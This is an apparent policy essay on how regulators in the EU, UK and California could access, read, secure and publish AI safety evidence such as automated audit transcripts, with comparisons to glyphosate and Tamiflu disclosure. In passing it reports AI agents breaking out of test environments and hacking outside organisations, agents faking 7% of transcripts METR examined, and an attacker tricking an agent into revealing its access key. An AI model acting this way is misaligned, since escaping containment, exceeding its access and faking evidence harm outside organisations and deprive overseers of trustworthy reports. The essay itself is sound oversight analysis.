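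The US government dropped its request in October, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By then Anthropic's approved customers had been able to use Mythos 5.1 for six weeks.

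Byrne's committee had identified the weakness before it wrote to Anthropic. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models. The committee praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents.

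The EU's AI Office has got further because it can compel companies to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily after their agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Both companies have since replied. The requests cover external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether a model can break out of its test environment. These topics have more to do with containing models than with how tests are graded, but the AI Office could easily follow a question about external evaluation by asking who or what scored the tests.

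Legal powers are also limited when the company is in another country. In June the US government temporarily banned foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If it did so again, EU law could require Anthropic to give European officials access to a model while US law forbade it.

### Who would read it

An official who receives an entire automated audit has a lot to read. The figures below assume that an official spends an hour on each audit session and a minute on each transcript in Anthropic's search for break-ins, and works 1,650 hours a year.

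| Material | Amount | One person's reading time |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample with a 95% chance of including a mistake, if the judge wrongly passes 2% of sessions | About 150 sessions | 4 weeks |
| Every session for one model in Anthropic's behavioural audit | About 4,100 sessions | 2.5 years |
| Every transcript that the first filter flagged in the search for break-ins | 9.2 million transcripts | 93 years |

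*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Reading the flagged transcripts would take the whole safety team about two and a half years if it did nothing else. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which urged the Commission to use its new powers, said about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

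Even these small numbers of staff could do useful work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks. A study of that size at each of eight developers every year would need about five full-time staff. Officials could also learn a lot from a well-chosen sample.

Skill is harder for officials to get than time. METR's staff knew which questions to ask about training, and an official who didn't might accept a reassuring answer. Faked transcripts can fool even an expert. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, agents had faked 7% of the transcripts METR examined. At that rate, a sample of 150 would contain about ten fakes, and a reader who took them at face value might count them as good behaviour.

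Officials who want to check more than a sample will have to use AI themselves. Their conclusions would then also be AI-produced safety evidence, so they would need to keep records of their own prompts, grades and human checks. Choosing a model would be difficult too, because the strongest ones come from the companies under supervision, and a developer's own model may miss the same problems as the AI judge it is checking. METR, for example, used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. A regulator could reduce this problem by using judges from two other companies and having people label a random sample, as researchers already do on a small scale.

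The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is less specialised in AI. California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 1,914 positions for the office in the governor's proposed budget, including 641 for grants and disaster funding, 533 for emergency management and 257 for public safety communications. None of its nine divisions is devoted to AI, though the office oversees the cybersecurity centre that receives developers' filings.

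Since SB 53 entitles Cal OES only to summaries, it needs a few people who can tell what is missing from a summary, not people to read thousands of transcripts. If a developer reports that an AI grader flagged 1.5% of sessions, someone who has run such tests would immediately ask whether anyone read the sessions it didn't flag, but a specialist in wildfires or network security might not think to ask.

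Cal OES has begun to attract people who understand SB 53 well enough to apply it, but developers want to hire them too. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report on the law by Ziosi and colleagues, now works at Cal OES. Another member of the writing group has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

Borrowing experts is the quickest remedy. The Commission can appoint independent specialists to evaluate a model, and the UK institute, which Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, is an obvious source. Sharing the evidence with the institute could be harder, because the AI Act lets EU authorities exchange confidential information with regulators abroad and the institute isn't a regulator.

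### Whether the evidence would stay secret

Companies have some reason to worry about leaks, because hackers have stolen confidential company information from regulators. In 2016 hackers took unpublished results from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders made more than $4 million by trading on them. In 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, which was assessing Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine. They leaked some of the documents they stole, and the agency found that they had altered some of the correspondence before leaking it.

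Neither case involved AI, but the second would be especially damaging if it happened to a collection of test transcripts. A forger could make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. The public would have no original to compare with the forgery, but hashes published in advance would expose it.

The best-documented breaches at an AI evaluator are METR's two near-misses. METR (2026) reports that the attacker in the March incident found an AI-written app that a researcher had put online, with a flaw that silently disabled its login check. The attacker asked an AI agent running there to reveal its access key, then used the key for three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because it routinely runs huge evaluations and is used to odd error messages. A regulator that re-graded audits with AI would generate similar traffic and could miss a theft for the same reason.

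In May, attackers probed a METR transcript viewer that had a bug exposing a database. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some sensitive data added by mistake. METR took the viewer down when it learned that hackers were targeting it, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An outside security researcher eventually found the bug, and METR believes the attackers never did.

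METR's precautions limited the harm. The researcher whose app failed had no access to sensitive data, so the attacker couldn't reach any through that account. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones. A government office could copy these precautions, but they only work if staff label the data correctly, which METR failed to do in May. It would be safer for the office to hold less data by reading transcripts on the developer's premises.

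A model that officials run themselves could also affect outside organisations, a risk that doesn't arise when they only read documents or re-grade existing transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the UK institute was running Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards when the model affected real organisations during the institute's hacking exercise.

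### What officials have done so far

The Commission is close to its first formal investigations under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent hacks and could open them in December or January. Officially, the Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. It also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

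OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so at least five months will have passed before any proceedings begin. That is reasonable for a case that could end in a large fine, since the companies have a right to defend themselves, but it is slow for deciding whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2 while the Commission was still gathering information about earlier models.

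The Commission may also lack the authority to act on the evidence it has. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents broke out during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, officials could read every transcript of a dangerous test but have no power to respond until the company released the model.

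Similarly, SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack, its first big test, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August the company wanted the state to toughen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena is the strongest step California has taken over the incident, and it shows that the Attorney General can demand information from a developer before suing it. But Bonta acted after a public scandal,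 and he would have no reason to investigate a flawed AI grader that nobody outside the company had heard of.

The UK institute can discover a problem but cannot order a company to fix it. Byrne's committee warns that nothing guarantees action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety, and it lists the lack of power to halt a release among its ten gaps. The institute's main leverage is publication. This weakens the case for replacing public reporting with confidential access, because officials without legal powers may need the public's attention to get a company to act.

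### Pressure from companies and governments

Officials who deal with the same few companies every week may start to see things as the companies do. The AI Office told Soares that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office's early requests for information left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal talks can be quicker than formal requests and may get franker answers. But the Act's fines for misleading information seem to cover only answers to formal requests, so a company probably takes less risk if it gives an overly favourable account in a meeting.

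Job moves can have the same effect. In September the chair of another Commons committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA. ARIA doesn't regulate AI developers, and Onwurah didn't accuse Clifford of passing anything on, but a developer might hesitate to share its training methods with a government whose advisers may later work for a rival.

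Governments also have aims that compete with safety. The White House wanted to see new models first partly "because they're American companies", the official who spoke to Politico said. Britain wants AI investment as well as safe AI. The Commission is under pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". That fine was under a different law, but officials weighing a case against OpenAI or Anthropic will know of his warning.

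Secrecy makes these problems harder to detect. If an official reads a worrying audit and decides not to act, perhaps for a good reason, nobody outside the office can tell whether the official chose not to act or never read the audit. An embedded evaluator may be just as timid, but METR at least admitted publicly that its need for good relationships influenced its work.

### Making sure that somebody acts

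A law could require officials to respond to the evidence they receive, for instance by giving them 30 days to tell a developer in writing whether its evidence supports its conclusion and what else they need to see. They might still be wrong or too lenient, but they couldn't ignore the file, and a later inquiry could check what they knew. SB 53 imposes no such duty on Cal OES, so officials there could leave an internal-use summary unread without breaking the law.

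Whistleblowers can make up for some of the shortage of staff by telling officials which test to look at, so that they don't have to search thousands of transcripts. California depends heavily on whistleblowers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the state's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Yet *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. An engineer who maintains an AI grader may not qualify for protection, even though they may know more about its mistakes than the risk team does.

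Legislatures can use reports to check on the officials themselves. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send lawmakers an annual report on AI incidents, but it has a mixed record of reporting on its own work. It once expected to finish a new emergency call system by 2022 and now expects to finish it in 2030. The California Senate committee's staff wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges". The project is unrelated to AI, but this experience suggests that lawmakers should ask for specific numbers instead of a general account.

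They could ask how many risk summaries Cal OES received, how many it questioned, how often a developer refused to answer, and how many of the underlying transcripts anyone in government had read. None of those numbers would help a rival or an attacker, so Cal OES could publish them too.

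## What redaction costs in public trust

Even if officials read the evidence carefully and act on it, the public sees only the result. People may believe a safety claim without good grounds, or not believe it despite having them. Trust here means believing the claim, and it is warranted when what people can see, including the record of whoever checked the evidence, justifies that belief.

Secrecy can make a report less trustworthy without reducing the public's trust in it. In the invented audit, a developer that silently left out its human check would lose no trust, but its readers would believe a failure rate less than half the likely true rate. If the developer marked the omission, readers would rightly trust the number less.

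### Black boxes with nothing under them

The most direct evidence on how people react to redaction concerns a plane crash. TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but a persistent theory holds that a US Navy missile hit the plane and the government covered it up. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup*, gave a short, balanced account of the dispute to 2,524 people recruited online. One group then read three official documents that supported the fuel-tank explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so text seemed to be missing although none was. A control group read old recipes.

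Everyone rated five statements on a six-point scale, including one about how likely it was that the government was covering up the true cause. The researchers averaged the answers so that a higher score meant a stronger belief in a conspiracy, and counted people above the midpoint as believers. They repeated the experiment in 2015 with 2,515 new people. This time, the group shown the redactions also read that the government considered them necessary for aviation safety and national security.

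| What people read | Average score, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average score, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

The black boxes raised the average score by 0.15 standard deviations in 2014, which is a small effect. But the documents themselves had only a modest effect, so it helps to work out how much of their benefit the boxes cancelled:

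share of benefit lost = (score with boxes − score without) ÷ (score with recipes − score without)

That comes to about 70% in 2014 and about half in 2015. The stated reason may have helped a little, but the experiments used different people more than a year apart, and the difference between their results could easily have arisen by chance. The 2015 experiment does show that a plausible reason didn't remove the effect.

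Nyhan and colleagues expected the redaction boxes to have more influence on people inclined to believe in conspiracies. They found no consistent difference, and in 2014 the increase was clear only among people without that inclination. A company therefore can't assume that only conspiracy-minded readers will mind its redactions. But people who read the redacted documents were no more suspicious on average than people who read recipes, so the study doesn't justify publishing nothing.

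The participants weren't a representative sample of Americans, and an old plane crash is very different from an AI safety report. The researchers expect real redactions to have a larger effect, especially when news stories draw attention to them. Nyhan (2016) gives the example of 28 pages that the US government withheld from an official report on the September 11 attacks. Withholding them fuelled claims that the government was hiding evidence of Saudi complicity.

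The documents without black boxes looked just like documents with unmarked cuts, so a developer that cared only about being believed could avoid the whole loss of trust by cutting text silently. Its readers would be worse informed than if it had used the boxes. In the crash experiment, the official account was right, so suspicion took people further from the truth. But a developer's claim may be wrong, and then suspicion is useful.

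### Does openness earn trust?

If redaction lowers trust, greater openness should raise it. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies of government transparency, found that it does, but the average effect was small (0.13). Even that may be too high, because many observational studies measure transparency and trust from the same source, as Ripamonti points out in a thesis on government disclosure. Someone who already likes the government may rate it as both open and trustworthy. Experiments largely avoid this problem and tend to give more ambiguous results.

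*Transparency and trust*, which reports three experiments on a government organisation, calls transparency a "hygiene factor" because it didn't raise trust but could lower it when people were disappointed by how open the organisation was. A heavily redacted report seems quite likely to cause that disappointment.

*Latent transparency and trust in government* used two survey experiments to test whether people value the right to see government records more than anything they would find in them. Trust in government agencies stayed the same or fell slightly when American adults were told about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. This suggests that people may not trust an AI company more once they hear that an official could ask for the transcripts.

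The effect of transparency also depends on people's prior knowledge and trust in government. *Transparency and Trust in Government* describes an online experiment in which low transparency made an authority seem less competent to people who knew little about the subject. High transparency made it seem more benevolent, but only to those who also tended to distrust government. Most people know very little about AI testing, so publishing more might increase trust somewhat among sceptics.

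None of this is a good argument for secrecy, because trust isn't the only reason to publish. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 records from 25 years of research and found that transparency was better at reducing corruption and improving financial management than at producing trust. Publishing an audit that exposes a bad AI judge may well lower confidence in the developer, which would be a success.

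### What people say about AI companies and their regulators

Public trust in AI companies is already low. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in 2025, about 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States.

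In a Gallup survey of Americans in the spring of 2025, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Fewer wanted the government or AI companies to do it.

These questions measure different things. People who want an independent expert to run a test may not believe a particular expert whom the company invited in, and none of the questions asked whether people would accept a conclusion based on evidence they couldn't see. The surveys also came before the agent hacks of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds. Still, the results are a problem for tiered disclosure in the United States, because it requires people to rely on a government that most of them don't expect to regulate AI well.

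### Glyphosate

Europe has already had this argument about pesticides. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies were answering slightly different questions, and they used different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies, while EFSA also used unpublished ones submitted by manufacturers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether EFSA had better evidence or had trusted the companies too much.

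In late 2016, EFSA partly gave way and shared raw data from the unpublished cancer studies with a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised IARC's panel and was also working for lawyers suing glyphosate's maker, re-analysed the data and reported eight increases in tumours that he said the regulators had missed. EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency stood by their conclusions. The dispute continued, but both sides could now argue about specific data, and critics could check Portier's work as well as EFSA's.

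EFSA still withheld the parts of the studies that described methods and discussed results. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals in two cases, one brought by four MEPs. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and the court decided that this covered studies of what glyphosate does once farmers spray it. The manufacturers' commercial interests therefore couldn't justify withholding them.

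By then more than a million people had signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for the EU to base pesticide approvals on published studies. Under Regulation 2019/1381, which took effect in March 2021, EFSA by default publishes the studies supporting an application early in its assessment, without waiting for a request. A company that wants to keep a passage secret has to convince EFSA that disclosure could significantly harm the company, and the passage must normally fall into a listed category such as manufacturing processes.

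The regulation also makes it harder for companies to leave out studies that turn out badly, because they must notify EFSA of each study when they commission it, before anyone knows the result. AI developers could do the same by registering an automated audit, including its scenarios and judge, before running it.

It is unclear how much the change increased trust. EU surveys found that more people trusted EU institutions for information about food risks in 2022 than in 2019. But trust in food companies also rose, and the pandemic came in between, so not much of the increase can be attributed to the new rules.

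### Tamiflu

The dispute over Tamiflu is a better test of confidential access, because a regulator had seen problems that other officials ignored. Governments stockpiled this flu drug in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent about £424 million. Many officials believed it prevented serious complications. Much of the support for that belief came from a 2003 analysis of ten trials, eight of them unpublished.

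The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had examined the trials, was more cautious, and the drug's American label said that nobody had shown it to prevent such complications. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nevertheless promoted the drug partly as a way to prevent them. Confidential access had led the FDA to a careful conclusion, but the CDC still spent public money and risked its reputation on a stronger claim.

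In 2009 researchers working with Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the trial data on its flu drug Tamiflu. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from revealing that the agreement existed, and they didn't sign. They eventually got the full reports, some from the European Medicines Agency and, in 2013, from Roche. Their 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2015 analysis of individual patients' data, indirectly funded by Roche, was more favourable. Experts still disagreed, as they had about glyphosate, but people outside Roche could now take part in the debate.

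In 2014 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a policy that, after the decision on a medicine, it would publish the clinical reports the company had submitted. Companies propose redactions and justify each one, and the agency decides which to accept. In the first year of publication, from October 2016, it released about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted roughly a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and the accepted ones affected about 130 pages, or 0.01% of the total. Redactions to protect patients' privacy were far more common.

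That is clear evidence that most claims of commercial sensitivity fail when someone other than the company judges them. A larger share would probably succeed for AI safety evidence, because a clinical report contains little about how to manufacture the drug, while a transcript may contain a working attack or details of a training method. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a company's first list of redactions as the minimum it needs.

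Drug companies warned that publication would damage research. AbbVie sued the EMA in 2013 to stop it releasing reports on its arthritis drug Humira, but dropped the case a year later after the two sides agreed on redactions. Any effect on innovation is hard to isolate, since a new drug takes about a decade to develop and many other factors affect its development. Companies kept applying to sell medicines in Europe, which is too large a market to abandon over a published report. The burden on officials was easier to see. The EMA suspended publication for most medicines in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and didn't resume it until 2023.

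### Where the comparison with AI fails

Neither dispute involved grading by AI, and some of the differences make publication harder for AI. A future model might learn from published transcripts how to pass a test, a risk that doesn't arise with rats in a toxicity study. AI developers also depend much more on secrecy than drug and pesticide companies, which can publish results and still profit from them because they have patents and periods in which rivals may not rely on their test data.

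Delay is another problem. A medicine stays the same for decades, so a report published months after approval is still useful. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three months after Mythos 5.1. At the EMA's pace, the public might receive the evidence about a model just as its successor arrived.

EFSA and the EMA also had strong leverage over companies, which can't sell a pesticide or medicine in Europe without approval, but the AI Office doesn't approve models before release. The argument that won the glyphosate cases, about emissions into the environment, has no obvious equivalent for a model's failure rate.

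AI safety evidence is easier to redact in one respect. Most sessions in an automated audit involve invented users, whereas the EMA has to go through enormous numbers of pages to remove details that could identify real patients.

### Reactions to METR's redacted report

Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment of the company, yet many informed readers still believed the report. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote that the findings mattered because information about AI's risks had come primarily from the companies themselves. They also reported that METR is funded by donations, which gave readers some reason to trust it without seeing the evidence it had seen.

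Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He noted that the report had led many people to expect faster progress, though it changed his own view only a little because he already expected this. He took METR to be implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. He wants Congress to see the full report, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

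Others were angrier. Brinsa complained that the public "got the verdict without the evidence", and thought the real issue was how little outsiders get to see and how late they see it. Byrne, whose parliamentary committee has asked for the full text, told Anthropic that its reason for refusing strengthened concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

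This case differs from the plane-crash experiment, in which the government had written the reassuring documents and appeared to have redacted them, so a suspicious reader had only one party to suspect. Here, METR wrote an alarming report and Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz guessed that the missing evidence would strengthen METR's case, and Byrne questioned Anthropic's motives, but neither suggested that METR was hiding anything. When the author and the redactor are separate, suspicion seems to fall on the redactor.

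A few reactions from people who follow AI closely or scrutinise it for a living are limited evidence about public trust. Readers also believe an alarming conclusion more easily than a reassuring one when the evidence is redacted, because they assume that a company would hide bad news. If METR had concluded that progress was *not* accelerating and then disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, readers would surely have responded much less favourably.

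Anthropic's agreement with the report is weaker support than it might seem. White told the committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. Companies don't usually endorse worrying findings about themselves, which makes the statement more credible. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and some investors would see "improving twice as fast" as good news.

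### Do redaction statements and independent reviews help?

The 2015 experiment suggests that giving a reason for redactions doesn't help much by itself. But the experiment's note explaining the redactions was weaker than METR's redaction statements. It came from the government that had supposedly made the cuts, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the official conclusion depended on the missing text.

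The reassuring statement METR published in May is more credible because METR also published a much less reassuring one in November. If an evaluator always reported that nothing important was missing, readers would learn to ignore that assurance.

A statement about redactions also has to be where people will read it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it explained in a note on independence, and a footnote to that note, that the redactions hadn't affected its conclusions. Sato still had to repeat this in the comments. METR put the statements at the top of its May and November reports, which is an improvement.

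Independent review of the redactions should do more for warranted trust, since the reviewer knows what was redacted. But a reviewer who can only comment on the company's choices, as METR (2025) did for Anthropic's first sabotage report, has to persuade the company to change them. The EMA, by contrast, could refuse redactions, and it refused about three-quarters of those proposed on commercial grounds.

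Such a review can also create more trust than it deserves. For example, METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave unpublished evidence out of its February 2026 report. A reader who learned only that an independent organisation had no complaint about the redactions would be wrongly reassured about the omissions too. The reviewer has to assess omissions as well, or a company can get a clean review by leaving unfavourable evidence out of the report.

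Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the plane-crash design with an AI safety report. Participants would read either the full text, a version with unmarked cuts, a version with marked cuts and the company's reason for them, or a version with marked cuts and an independent reviewer's statement on whether the conclusion still holds. The researchers should ask participants whether they believe the model is safe, what they think its failure rate is, and how sure they are of that estimate. The version with unmarked cuts would probably do best if researchers measured only belief, so they need the estimates to see which version leaves people closest to the truth.

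The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect as large as that of the black boxes in 2014 would take about 700 people per group. If a reviewer's statement recovered only half of that loss, detecting the recovery would take about 2,800 per group, or more than 11,000 people across the four versions. A survey that big would still be a small expense for a company that wants the public to accept its redactions.
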